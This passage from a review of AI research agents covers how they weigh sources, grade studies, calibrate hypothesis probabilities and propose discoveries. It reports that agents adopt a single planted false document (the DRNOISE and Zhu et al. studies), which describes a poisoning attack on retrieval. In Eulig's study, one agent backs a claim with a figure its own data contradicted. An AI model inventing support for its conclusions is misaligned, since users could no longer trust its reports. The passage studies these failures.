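Asking a second model would have helped little, because the models mostly identified the same retractions. All three missed the same 125 of the 161. Even when a model identified a retraction, it often gave the wrong reason. Gemma 3 reported correctly that *Nature* had retracted a paper on superconductivity near room temperature, but attributed this to fabricated data. According to the retraction notice, the paper misdescribed where the materials came from, how the authors made their measurements and how they processed the data.

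The models rarely made the opposite mistake. When given the full text of unretracted articles, they wrongly reported a retraction in about 0.1% of their usable answers. They would still be unreliable for deciding which papers deserve retraction. When Thelwall asked Gemma 3 whether published articles contained clear errors of method, it answered yes for at least 97% of the articles in every journal. These results don't apply to an agent that looks up each paper's retraction status online, a check that is easy to build into a scaffold.

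An agent that searches well can still give too much weight to a single false document. *DRNOISE* (2026) tested agents on 100 questions that they could answer only by combining several records. It then added one false document to the material for each question and kept all the accurate records.

| Model | Accuracy without the false document | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% |
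| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% |

The agents had often already retrieved accurate records when they adopted the false answer. General instructions to verify claims reduced the damage but didn't eliminate it. The scaffold also seems to matter, since GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 66 points in this one and 48 points in another. The false document has an advantage on these questions because no accurate record states the answer directly. Scientific questions are often similar, with the evidence scattered over several papers and a confident summary elsewhere.

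Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, found a similar weakness in agents that write long reports. When their sources included one false document, the agents adopted its conclusion in 54.7% of reports on average, compared with none when it was absent. The rate varied with the source's apparent authority and writing style. Adding more false documents didn't consistently raise the rate, which suggests that the agents weren't simply counting sources.

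The models behind most of these agents had identified the same documents as misleading when asked to check them separately. So these agents could spot the false claims but didn't do so while writing a report. Checks before and after the research lowered the adoption rate, but Zhu and colleagues found no combination that brought it to zero.

### Curated sources in superconductivity

One way to keep bad sources from getting too much weight is to remove them in advance. Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models* for the cuprates, ceramics of copper and oxygen that conduct electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures. Physicists discovered these superconductors in 1986 and still disagree about how they work. Some early experiments remain central, while others led to conclusions the field has since abandoned, so a newcomer can't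 tell from a paper alone how much weight to give it.

The team built the collection from the references of 15 review articles that experts had recommended. They added 28 experimental papers because the most recent review dated from 2020, which brought the total to 3,279. A language model sorted the papers into theory and experiment by title and abstract, and the team kept the 1,726 experimental ones. A panel of 12 experts then wrote 67 questions, some with agreed answers and others on points where experiments conflict.

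Six systems answered the questions in December 2024. ChatGPT-4o, Perplexity, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro could search the web. The other two used only the curated papers. One was NotebookLM, a Google product that answers from documents the user supplies, and the other was a custom retrieval system that could also return figures. Experts graded the answers without knowing which system wrote them. They gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points on each of four criteria: balance between competing views, completeness, brevity and supporting evidence.

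The four web-based systems often cited popular articles or unreviewed preprints, and sometimes repeated a theorist's speculation without a caveat. NotebookLM beat all four on balance, completeness and evidence, and was slightly ahead on brevity. The custom system's text was weaker than NotebookLM's, and Guo and colleagues attribute this to the custom system's simpler retriever. The custom system's figures were better than Perplexity's, which included artists' impressions from the web.

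The curated papers are probably not the only reason NotebookLM did well. It also had a glossary of materials and terms, and instructions to summarise the major points of view and to prefer experimental results over theories. Those instructions may explain some of its lead in balance. The study also didn't run the same model with and without the papers, which would have separated their effect from the model's.

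The remaining failures occurred even though the right papers were in the collection. One concerned how electrons pair up in cuprates with added electrons. Early experiments suggested s-wave pairing, which is about equally strong in every direction, but later work revised this conclusion. Systems cited the early evidence without mentioning the revision. To avoid this mistake, a system would have had to recognise that the later papers addressed the same question and changed the answer. Publication dates alone wouldn't have been enough, since an old result can still be correct.

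Another question was about the evidence for a quantum critical point, a transition between two states of matter at absolute zero that might explain much of the cuprates' strange behaviour. The experts listed ten kinds of evidence that a full answer should mention, such as a peak in the specific heat at low temperature, but even the best answers covered only a few. The systems matched wording and did not see connections between experiments that a physicist would have seen, so they missed relevant papers that never used the words "quantum critical point" and gave those papers no weight.

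The systems also couldn't check authors' interpretations against their data. When asked how large vortices (small whirlpools of current that form in a magnetic field) are in these superconductors, neither system that returned images found the figure the experts wanted, which shows that vortices spread over about 100 ångströms, a surprisingly large distance. Both systems relied on what authors said about their figures, so they couldn't give less weight to an author who overinterpreted a plot.

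All six systems did well on simpler factual questions, and several experts found that answers improved after follow-up questions. The models are now two years old, and Guo and colleagues report that newer ones handle text better but still struggle to retrieve figures.

A curated collection also reflects its makers' judgements about how much weight sources deserve. A paper on cuprates had zero weight if the 15 reviews left it out and it was not among the 28 additions. This may be an acceptable trade-off in a mature field with good reviews. A young field may have no reviews to start from, so a team would need specialists to choose the papers one by one.

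### A map of opinion in the same field

Cheng, He and colleagues (2026) reached a more optimistic conclusion in a later study of superconductivity, *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* They collected 179,538 publications from 1950 to 2025 and kept the most-cited 10% from each year. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini then scored each remaining paper from 0 to 5 on its support for each of nine proposed mechanisms of superconductivity, including electron–phonon coupling, in which vibrations of the crystal bind electrons into pairs. Of these papers, 5,446 supported at least one mechanism.

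The resulting map matches what physicists know about their field's history. Electron–phonon coupling dominates the early decades, and support splits among several rival mechanisms after the discovery of the cuprates. Papers that favour a magnetic mechanism draw heavily on neutron scattering, which is well suited to detecting magnetic fluctuations. The scores changed little when Cheng and colleagues reworded the prompt or varied the randomness of the output. Switching models made the largest difference, although this test covered only 50 papers and models from one company.

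This shows that a model can identify what a paper argues, but not that it can judge which papers to believe, because gpt-5-mini scored the papers one at a time and never had to choose between them. Mistakes on single papers can also average out over thousands of papers, whereas the answer to a question about pairing in one material may depend on three or four. The map could show opinion only in highly cited papers, because the study had discarded the rest.

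The study does include an explicit weighting, but the researchers designed it and the model had no part in it. They multiplied each paper's score $O_i$ by its number of citations $C_i$ and by a factor that favours newer techniques:

$$O_i^* = Z\, O_i\, C_i\, \frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{j=1}^{N_i} e^{-0.05\,(2026 - t_j)}.$$

Here $N_i$ is the number of techniques the paper uses, $t_j$ is the year in which technique $j$ was introduced, and $Z$ is a constant. A paper with 1,000 citations counts 100 times as much as a similar one with 10, and a technique from 2006 counts about seven times as much as one from 1966. Neither factor depends on whether the result held up.

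For elemental superconductors such as lead and tin, the formula moved support away from electron–phonon coupling and towards other mechanisms. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this may reveal emerging reinterpretations, but it looks more like a fault in the weights, because electron–phonon coupling is the textbook explanation for these metals and among the most secure results in the field. The researchers acknowledge that a claim's citations don't necessarily reflect whether it is true, and that their method can't separate findings from authors' interpretations or supportive citations from critical ones.

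The two superconductivity studies are therefore compatible, because models can describe what a field has argued over the decades and still fail to identify that one of the arguments has been overturned. A better test of weighting would end the map's coverage just before a known reversal, such as the one over pairing, and check whether the weights already favoured the evidence that later prevailed.

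### Grading studies by their design

*Kurate* (Vowels and Cummins, September 2026) describes a system that weights papers by how well researchers designed and reported the study. The system collects a medical paper along with any registration and protocol, the documents in which researchers state their plans before a trial begins. Language models extract the relevant facts and link each one to a passage. Kurate then scores the paper on eight dimensions, each with its own weight.

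The table shows its scores for SPRINT, a well-known trial that compared two blood-pressure targets in 9,361 people. The scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The last column describes how each dimension would apply to a measurement on superconducting crystals.

| Dimension | Weight | SPRINT | For a measurement on crystals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical power | 1.35 | 1.00 | Needs a new definition, since a few good crystals may be enough |
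| Causal identification | 1.35 | 0.67 | Mostly about randomisation and blinding, so does not fit |
| Preregistration | 1.20 | 1.00 | Seldom exists |
| Selective reporting | 1.20 | 1.00 | Matters, but there is seldom a plan to compare with |
| Measurement validity | 1.00 | 1.00 | Carries over |
| Analysis planned in advance | 1.00 | 1.00 | Seldom exists |
| Reporting transparency | 0.45 | 0.83 | Carries over with different details |
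| Conflicts of interest and funding | 0.45 | 0.75 | Carries over |

To get the overall score, Kurate takes a weighted average:

$$q = \frac{\sum_i w_i r_i n_i}{\sum_i w_i r_i},$$

where $n_i$ is the rescaled score, $w_i$ the weight and $r_i$ the width of the original scale, which is 4 for conflicts of interest and 6 for everything else. SPRINT gets $43.5/47.1 = 0.92$, an A. The lowest A is 0.83, and the lowest C is 0.50.

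A paper can be excluded whatever its grade if it has a "dealbreaker", such as a missing control group, compromised randomisation, or outcomes that differ from the ones the researchers registered. In the pain example, Kurate would probably exclude the four uncontrolled studies and keep the trial. Averages alone can hide such flaws. Of 4,347 papers, 280 got an A, and Kurate excluded 72 of those. In all, it excluded 2,287 papers, flagged 1,835 for caution or a manual check, and accepted 225 without reservation.

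Vowels and Cummins compared the facts Kurate extracted from 60 documents with experts' labels. Kurate matched 221 of 242 items in trial protocols and 294 of 370 in published results. Nobody has checked the grades or the exclusions in the same way, because no set of expert-graded papers exists. The researchers also haven't tested whether Kurate makes the same decision when run twice on the same paper.

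The criteria already fit some medical papers badly. Only 4.3% of papers from before 2000 got a C or better, compared with 71.0% of those from 2020 onwards. Research may have improved, but Vowels and Cummins note that registrations and protocols have also become easier to find. An old trial can lose marks for lacking a document that nobody required at the time. The same rule would work even less well in superconductivity research because, as Guo and colleagues point out, some early experiments still matter a great deal.

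A team that reused Kurate's rubric unchanged in physics would discard much of the field's best evidence. This isn't a defect in Kurate, which Vowels and Cummins built for medicine. Suppose Kurate gave a paper reporting a careful crystal measurement full marks for measurement validity, transparency and conflicts of interest, and a neutral score for everything else. The paper would get 0.61, a C. If Kurate also gave it the lowest score for having no preregistration and no analysis plan, it would get 0.47, a D. The dealbreakers on control groups, randomisation and registration could then exclude it.

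The general procedure could carry over to physics, where it would still be useful to link each judgement to a passage, treat missing information differently from bad information, and keep fatal flaws out of the average. Physicists would have to supply the criteria, based on their standards of evidence. A team could then test the new grades on older papers by checking whether highly graded results held up better in later experiments than low-graded ones.

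## Judging and proposing hypotheses outside a familiar field

Even after grading every paper properly, an agent still has to tell the user how likely the hypothesis is to be true. That depends on how often the same findings would turn up if the hypothesis were false, which specialists learn from years of watching promising results fail.

### Weight of evidence

The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A finding multiplies the odds by a number called the Bayes factor, which is how likely the finding is if the hypothesis $H$ is true, divided by how likely it is otherwise. The weight of evidence is the logarithm of that factor:

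$$w = \log \frac{P(\text{finding} \mid H)}{P(\text{finding} \mid \text{not } H)} = \log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0},$$

where $p_0$ is the probability of the hypothesis before the finding and $p_1$ the probability after it.

Suppose an agent gives a hypothesis even odds. In its old field, a certain finding appears in 60% of cases where such a hypothesis is true and 20% of cases where it is false. The Bayes factor is 3, so the finding raises the probability from 50% to 75%. In the new field, the finding still appears in 60% of cases where the hypothesis is true, but other causes produce it more often, so it also appears in 35% of cases where the hypothesis is false. The Bayes factor is now about 1.7, so the finding should carry about half as much weight on the log scale and raise the probability to only about 63%.

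An error of 12 points becomes more serious as independent findings accumulate, because their weights add up. After four such findings, an agent that still used the old factor would report 99% when the evidence justified only 90%, so its real chance of being wrong would be about ten times what it believed.

### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster can fail at calibration or discrimination, and neither failure implies the other. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so about 70% of the hypotheses given a probability of 70% turn out to be true. Discrimination is the ability to rank true hypotheses above false ones, whatever the probabilities are. A common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true hypothesis gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives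 1.

If half of 100 hypotheses are true, a forecaster that gives each one a 50% probability is perfectly calibrated but does not discriminate at all between true and false hypotheses. Its Brier score (the average squared error) is 0.25. A forecaster that gives every true hypothesis 10% and every false one 5% ranks them perfectly, but its Brier score is 0.41, which is much worse.

The second forecaster is far more useful, because anyone who knows some of the answers can correct its scale by reading 10% as "true" and 5% as "false". This kind of correction doesn't help the first forecaster. So when an agent does badly in a new field, which of the two abilities it has lost matters a great deal.

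### Biological hypotheses in EDB-Bio

Igoe and colleagues built EDB-Bio, released in October 2026, to measure both. It has 96,000 training episodes and 6,000 test episodes from three biological domains:

- In the drug domain, a typical hypothesis is that a certain drug makes a certain gene more active in one line of cancer cells.
- In the gene-dependency domain, the hypothesis is that a line of cancer cells needs a certain gene to grow. Researchers test this by disabling the gene with CRISPR, a tool for editing DNA.
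- In the genetic-association domain, the hypothesis is that people with a certain DNA variant tend to have more or less of some trait.

Each hypothesis comes from a real experiment whose result the model doesn't see. The model reads up to 16 results from other experiments and states a probability that the hidden result supports the hypothesis. For a question about a drug, the evidence might include the same drug in other cells, other drugs that work the same way, and some unrelated measurements. Biologists with PhDs ranked the kinds of evidence by relevance. Half of the hypotheses in each domain are true.

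In July 2026, the team tested two frontier models, both with a high setting for reasoning.

| Forecaster | Brier, drugs | Brier, gene dependency | Brier, genetic associations | Average Brier | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.339 | 0.268 | 0.257 | 0.288 | 0.737 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.338 | 0.292 | 0.202 | 0.277 | 0.752 |
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 |

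Both models ranked hypotheses much better than chance, but on average their probabilities were worse than a constant guess. Only Claude Opus 5 beat the constant guess, and only on genetic associations. The models' probabilities were mostly too low.

The benchmark's design may partly explain this. Only about 9% of measurements in the full drug dataset show a significant effect, and 9.7% of the gene–cell pairs in the gene-dependency data are dependencies. Given these rates, a model could reasonably start from a low probability and then lose points because Igoe and colleagues had balanced the test at 50%, which is a prior shift. This shift would also explain why Claude Opus 5's calibration was much better on genetic associations, which come from a catalogue of mostly positive results. But telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration only modestly and worsened their rankings,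 so either the low starting point isn't the whole problem or models can't easily replace it when asked.

### Evidence with too much or too little weight

EDB-Bio reveals one piece of evidence at a time, so the change in a model's probability after each piece shows how much weight the model gave it. On average, every model's probability rose after supporting evidence and fell after refuting evidence, but by the wrong amount.

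In the drug domain, all the models gave too little weight to results from other drugs with the same mechanism. The models that Igoe and colleagues had not trained also gave too much weight to summaries of a drug's effects across the whole genome, which are weak evidence about any single gene. This overweighting was especially clear in Claude Opus 5. A biologist would probably do the opposite, because two drugs that block the same protein often have similar effects, while a drug that changes thousands of genes may not affect the one in question.

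For genetic associations, the experts ranked another variant in the same gene, linked to the same trait, as the best evidence. Every model instead gave more weight to the original variant's links with other traits. Since all the models disagreed with the experts in the same way, the experts' ranking may be partly wrong, as Igoe and colleagues acknowledge. For gene dependencies, the models largely followed the experts' ranking.

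The models also overreacted. Igoe and colleagues measured this with a slope, $\beta$, that relates the size of each update to how much more often the hypothesis turned out to be true. A slope of 1 means that updates are the right size, and a slope of 0.5 means that they are twice as large as they should be on the log scale, as in the 75% example above. The untrained open model Qwen3, answering without step-by-step reasoning, had a slope of 0.13, so its updates were about eight times too large. The best model trained on EDB-Bio had a slope of 0.89, and the frontier models fell between these two values. These slopes somewhat exaggerate the problem for models that write out their probabilities, because random variation between answers looks like overreaction.

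A large response to evidence is therefore not a sign of good judgement. On average over all 16 pieces of evidence, Qwen3 moved its odds furthest towards the truth, by a factor of about 2.7, and Claude Opus 5 moved its odds least, by about 1.4. Yet Qwen3 had the worst Brier score, because it also moved its odds a long way when it shouldn't have.

### Training with proper scoring rules

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. It penalizes the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome. Penalizing the plain distance instead would reward exaggeration. If a hypothesis is true with probability 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 would then have an expected penalty of 0.42, while a forecast of 1 would have an expected penalty of 0.30. With squared distance, the expected penalties are 0.21 for the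 honest forecast and 0.30 for the exaggerated one.

Igoe and colleagues used this property to train Qwen3. The model reads the evidence and states a probability $p$, and its reward is

$$r = 1 - (p - \theta)^2,$$

where $\theta$ is 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false. Reinforcement learning then makes the answers that earned more reward more likely. They trained one version to answer at once and another to reason in text first. For a third version, the classifier, they replaced the part of the model that produces words with one that outputs a single number, and trained it with another proper rule based on the logarithm of the probability given to the truth. They call all three Ibis0.

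All versions beat the constant forecast in every domain. The classifier did best, with an average Brier score of 0.177 and an AUROC of 0.820. The two versions that state their probabilities in words were the best calibrated. Their stated probabilities differed from observed frequencies by about 3 percentage points on average, compared with 24 for Claude Opus 5 and 26 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Reasoning before answering did not help after training. The version that reasoned had a Brier score of 0.207, compared with 0.193 for the one that answered at once.

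Some of this success doesn't come from weighing evidence. In the genetic domain, the classifier gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.73 before receiving any evidence, and 16 pieces of evidence added only 0.05. Neighbouring DNA variants tend to be inherited together, so many of the test questions resemble associations in the training data. In the gene-dependency domain, the average probability started near 0.5 and rose by 0.18 with the evidence.

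A team with labelled answers can improve calibration more easily by fitting a curve that converts a model's stated probabilities into more accurate ones, without changing the model. This brought the untrained models close to Ibis0's calibration. The curve necessarily leaves the ranking unchanged, and someone has to supply the labels in a new field.

Igoe and colleagues also used Ibis0 to choose which experiment to look at next. For each candidate, a second model generates one hypothetical result that supports the candidate's own hypothesis and one that doesn't, and Ibis0 calculates how much each would reduce its uncertainty about the main hypothesis. The first experiment chosen this way reduced uncertainty by 0.155 bits, against at most 0.062 for any model asked directly to pick the most informative experiment. (A yes-or-no question at even odds contains one bit of uncertainty.) The Ibis0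 classifier both guided the choice and measured the reduction, which makes the 2.5-fold advantage less impressive. The method was only slightly ahead of Claude Opus 5 on a fairer measure, the probability assigned to the truth as experiments accumulate. Despite its good calibration, Ibis0 did no better than the other models when asked directly to pick an experiment.

### A biological domain left out of training

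Igoe and colleagues trained the classifier on two domains and tested it on the third to see what carries over to a new domain. Retention below is the share of the full training benefit that remained, where zero means no improvement over the untrained Qwen3.

| Domain left out | Brier, untrained | Brier, trained on the other two | Brier, trained on all three | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 0.363 | 0.254 | 0.206 | 70.0% |
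| Gene dependency | 0.286 | 0.234 | 0.171 | 45.6% |
| Genetic associations | 0.351 | 0.299 | 0.154 | 26.3% |

The Brier score can be split to show which ability survived. Forecasts go into bins, such as all those between 0.6 and 0.7, and then

$$\text{Brier} \approx \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}.$$

Reliability is the average squared gap between the forecasts in a bin and the share of that bin's hypotheses that are true, so a lower value is better, despite its name. Resolution measures how much the share of true hypotheses varies between bins, a form of discrimination. Uncertainty depends only on the overall share of true hypotheses and is 0.25 here.

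In the new domain, the model kept 58% to 86% of the improvement in reliability, or calibration. It kept almost none of the improvement in resolution, the ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones (9.8% for drugs, 0.4% for gene dependency and −7.1% for genetic associations).

The 70% retention is less impressive than it sounds because it is measured from a very low floor. In the drug domain, the model trained on the other two domains had a reliability of 0.021 and a resolution of 0.018, which gives a Brier score just above 0.25. It would have done as well by answering 50% every time. With that constant guess as the floor, retention falls to −8% for drugs, 21% for gene dependency and −51% for genetic associations. Training on other branches of biology mostly taught the model to stop making bad forecasts, and its forecasts beat the constant guess only in the gene-dependency domain.

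Even the encouraging calibration result may not extend to real changes of field. In all three domains, half the hypotheses are true and half are false by design, which Igoe and colleagues suggest may explain why calibration transferred. A model could have learned just to keep its answers centred on 50%. In a field where 10% of new hypotheses hold up, its probabilities would then be far too high. A better test would vary the share of true hypotheses between the training domains and the one left out. The study also used only one model family and three closely related domains.

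### Rules that fail in new conditions

The models in EDB-Bio judged hypotheses that someone else had written. An agent that proposes its own can make a subtler mistake, finding a rule that fits the data but explaining it incorrectly. Eulig (June 2026) documented this in *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, using a simulated particle detector buried in ice.

Fast charged particles give off light as they pass through ice. The agents had to find out whether the arrival times of the light could distinguish muons from electrons. A muon travels in a straight line, and the part of its track that sends light toward the detector produces a burst lasting a few nanoseconds at most. An electron sets off a compact shower of particles whose light arrives spread over about ten nanoseconds. The share of photons that arrive within one nanosecond of the first is therefore a good measure. At a distance of 10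 metres, the share was 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons.

Five agents using Claude Opus 4.6 received only the question and the simulator, and none of them found this measure. Three came close by calculating the share of photons that arrive in the first 20–25% of each event's total duration. At 10 metres this share separated the particles well but in the opposite direction, with 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons. The agents concluded that electrons produce the sharper initial burst, when in fact muons do.

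The real explanation was that an electron event produced about eight times as many photons as the other kind, so it was more likely to include a few very late ones. Those stretched the event's duration, so most of its photons fell into the first quarter of that time. At 25 metres the two kinds of event produced similar numbers of photons, and the measure was 0.51 for both.

Exposing the mistake required testing at a different distance, because the rule does work at 10 metres and held-out data from there would have fit it. The agents had learned a pattern that holds for one range of inputs and had explained it as a law. A detector physicist would immediately think to vary the distance, but this kind of mistake is harder to catch in an unfamiliar field, where neither the agent nor its user may know which condition to vary.

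Eulig found a correct-looking result with a wrong mechanism in 4 of 20 episodes with Claude Opus 4.6 and 3 of 8 with Gemini 2.5 models. The other details are as informative as the counts:

- When five agents received the formula for the good measure and the physics behind it, all five used it correctly. The failure was in finding the measure.
- Five agents received background notes that contained a false statement, that electrons have the larger early share. All five rejected it after looking at their data. One of them then defended a different measure by claiming that muon light has a natural spread of 10–15 nanoseconds, although its own results gave 6.73.
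- Prompts that required the agents to plan, test and challenge their conclusions removed the problem in Claude's five episodes, but both Gemini episodes with the same prompts had it.

Eulig proposes a test that needs no knowledge of the right answer. A checker uses the agent's explanation to predict what will happen in a condition that the agent did not use as support, then runs the simulation in that condition. If the prediction fails, a human reviews the claim. This test would have caught four of the seven cases. For the other three, Eulig had to calculate the good measure on the same data, which requires already knowing that measure. He designed both checks after finding the failures, so their success on these seven cases doesn't show how many new ones they would catch. A wrong explanation can also pass if it happens to predict correctly in the conditions tested.

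The study covers one simulation, Eulig alone classified the episodes, and stronger models have since replaced the ones tested. Its counts therefore can't be used to estimate how often current agents do this. But the case is clear, because anyone can recalculate the measures from the published data.

### From life science to batteries

Most hypotheses can't be tested in a simulator, so researchers often ask reviewers to score them. In *DiscoveryRSI*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model on records of its own earlier attempts to develop hypotheses. Reviewing agents compare the hypotheses, the system traces the better ones back to the steps that contributed to them, and training makes those steps more likely. The scaffold also changes between rounds.

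Zhong and colleagues first tested the system in four areas of life science, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge. The average quality score rose from 4.86 for the original model to 5.39 after two rounds. The gain ranged from 0.28 points for disease mechanisms to 0.94 for studies that combine several kinds of molecular data from large populations.

| Criterion | Original model | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
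| Falsifiability | 4.00 | 6.20 |
| Alternative explanations | 4.44 | 5.98 |
| Feasibility | 4.79 | 5.87 |
| Importance | 6.48 | 6.04 |
| Novelty | 4.87 | 4.58 |

The model got better at specifying a test and slightly worse at choosing something new and important to test. Skill at specifying tests should transfer between fields more easily, since any hypothesis needs a clear prediction and a comparison. Choosing what to test requires knowing what the field has already tried.

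Human reviewers rated each system higher on some criteria. The 27 doctors, medical students and bioscience PhD students assessed 292 proposals without knowing which system had written them. On a scale from 1 to 4, they rated DiscoveryRSI above GPT-6 Luna for importance (3.10 against 2.94) and for keeping claims within the evidence (3.37 against 3.16). They rated GPT-6 Luna higher for fit with the data, alternative explanations and how informative the results would be. Both systems scored 2.31 for advance over known work, the criterion on the form closest to novelty.

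Zhong and colleagues also looked for links between the hypotheses and papers published after each model's cut-off date. An AI judge found a useful connection, such as a relevant measurement or comparison, for 6.3% of DiscoveryRSI's hypotheses, 2.5% of those from GPT models and 2.3% of Claude's. The rate for DiscoveryRSI ranged from 16.9% for drug targets to 2.3% for clinical and population health. But the search for matching papers used only the first 6,000 characters of each proposal, and Claude's proposals had a median length of about 41,000 characters. The overall rates therefore partly depend on how early a proposal states its main points. Among proposals that passed the search, the judge found a useful connection for 20.8% of DiscoveryRSI's and 20.0% of Claude's.

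Zhong and colleagues then moved the system to batteries, with tasks on how batteries age and how to predict their health. It produced 351 hypotheses with an average quality score of 5.61, higher than its score in life science. This is weak evidence of transfer. The scores came from three AI reviews of each hypothesis, no human specialist took part, and only 165 scores were complete. Zhong and colleagues don't report a score for the original model on the same tasks, so the effect of the training is unknown. They also supplied a selection of battery research and added checks for operating conditions and physical plausibility, so people did some of the adapting.

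The AI reviewers face the same change of field as the system they are judging. They can recognise a clear prediction in any subject, but to judge whether a hypothesis about battery ageing is new or important, they need knowledge that may not carry over from the familiar field. A reviewer that knows little about batteries may give higher marks for novelty because fewer ideas look familiar. Battery researchers could settle this by scoring hypotheses from both the original and the trained model without knowing which model produced each one.

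### Results from the laboratory

Testing a hypothesis by experiment avoids the problem of unqualified judges. Several hypotheses from Co-Scientist, the Google system described earlier, have been checked against experiments. It proposed existing drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and some of them inhibited cancer cells in the laboratory at doses that patients could receive. It also proposed targets for treating liver fibrosis, and drugs aimed at them reduced scarring in human liver organoids. Its leading explanation for how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria matched what a team of microbiologists had found but not yet published.

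Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues at the research organisation FutureHouse built Robin and described it in *Nature*. Robin proposed treating dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, by helping cells in the retina clear away debris. It suggested ripasudil, a drug already in clinical use, and scientists found that the drug increased debris clearance in cultured cells. Robin then proposed a further experiment to find out why and analysed the data.

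These experiments show that agents can propose ideas that survive a first test. All the problems come from biomedicine, which has an enormous open literature, so the experiments can't show how well this ability transfers to other fields. We also don't know what share of all the proposals would have worked, because people chose which ones to test. A result in cells or organoids still needs much more testing before it can lead to a treatment.

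Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports laboratory tests of a more narrowly defined task. Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview had to design small proteins that attach to chosen targets, and they succeeded for 14 of the 15, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026). The experimenters had already decided what would count as success, but a hypothesis also has to be worth testing and often has to be new.

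### The dispute over Anthropic's enzyme system

Anthropic announced on 23 September 2026 that Claude had found a previously unknown biological system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system is built around a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. According to SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco*, about 950 agents running on Claude Mythos 5 spent 21 hours searching a huge database of protein sequences and narrowed some 3,500 candidates to 20. Their instructions were to look for uncharacterised genes next to reverse transcriptases and did not mention repeated DNA, but one agent, reading the raw letters of a DNA sequence, noticed a short motif repeated at regular intervals.

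The pattern resembles the repeats in CRISPR, which bacteria use against viruses and which scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA* reports that the agent counted the repeats, measured the gaps and searched the literature for earlier descriptions. Human scientists then did the laboratory work and found that cells copy the repeats into a set of short RNAs. Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptase.

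Researchers had already identified the enzyme in a very large virus. Goel (2026), in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*, describes Claude's contribution as recognising the significance of what surrounds the enzyme, especially the repeats and a second protein with an unknown function. According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, Anthropic acknowledged the earlier work.

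Some biologists objected to how much importance Anthropic gave the find. MIT Technology Review Japan's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* describes a widely shared post in which a biologist argued that finding clusters of strange genes and repeats is often the easy part. The head of the drug company Eli Lilly agreed. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota called the results very interesting but preliminary and pointed out that they don't demonstrate gene editing. But Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR editing, called the work "genuinely intriguing", and Anthropic had said clearly that it didn't yet know what ART does.

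The details that decide between these views mean little to an outsider. ART lacks the *cas* genes, which in CRISPR produce the proteins that cut DNA. The gaps between its repeats are 120 to 220 letters long, compared with about 30 in CRISPR, and SMARTmania notes that the team had not yet shown that the enzyme is active. Anthropic defends the comparison by arguing that only a handful of known systems share ART's combination of features, and that scientists can program all of them. A specialist can weigh that argument against the differences, but someone from another field may see the word "CRISPR" and think of gene editing. Shares in gene-editing companies fell shortly after the announcement.

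A second objection was about priority. Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently finished his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said his unpublished work described the same signatures. "It is essentially the same finding," he told CNN in an exchange reproduced by Scripps News. He had used Claude extensively and shared unpublished material with it, and he questioned whether the discovery was independent of his work. Anthropic replied that it had not trained the model on users' conversations, and NDTV found no established evidence that it had used Mestre's research.

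If Mestre's material had reached the model, the discovery would be leakage. If it hadn't, both sides could be right, with Claude finding the pattern independently and Mestre finding it first. Outsiders can't check which happened because they can't inspect the training data. Co-Scientist's result on bacteria also matched unpublished work, but the researchers already knew the answer and were using it as a test, so the match counted as a success.

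In either case, no literature search could have settled whether ART was new, because a search could show only that nobody had published a description of the repeats. The people likely to know about Mestre's results were his colleagues and perhaps others who study the same enzymes, and an agent, or a company new to the field, would have had to ask them.

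## Reusing methods and lessons from another field

Igoe and colleagues tested what carries over to a new domain when training changes a model's parameters. More often, the base model stays fixed, and the agent saves something from one task to use in the next.

| What the agent carries over | Example | What happens if it doesn't fit the new field |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | A function that reads spreadsheets | Often an error message |
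| Program | Equations that describe one chemical reaction | Poor predictions, if the agent tests them |
| Written rule | "Choose the simplest of several nearly tied models" | Usually no warning |
| Stored experience | Notes on what worked in earlier attempts | Usually no warning |
| Habit from training | Using the best-known software library | Sometimes an error, which the agent may blame on something else |

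Transfer is positive if what an agent carries over improves its results on new tasks, and negative if it makes them worse. A team can delete a bad tool or rule that the agent carries over, but not a behavior it learned in training.

### Separating transfer from extra effort

Comparing an agent's scores before and after practice isn't enough to measure transfer, because the same computing time spent practising something unrelated might also raise the score. Suppose an agent solves 50% of a set of physics problems, and 56% after practising on chemistry. If it reaches 55% after the same amount of practice on bookkeeping, only about one of the six points comes from chemistry specifically. The rest may come from lessons that help in any field, such as how to stay within a time limit.

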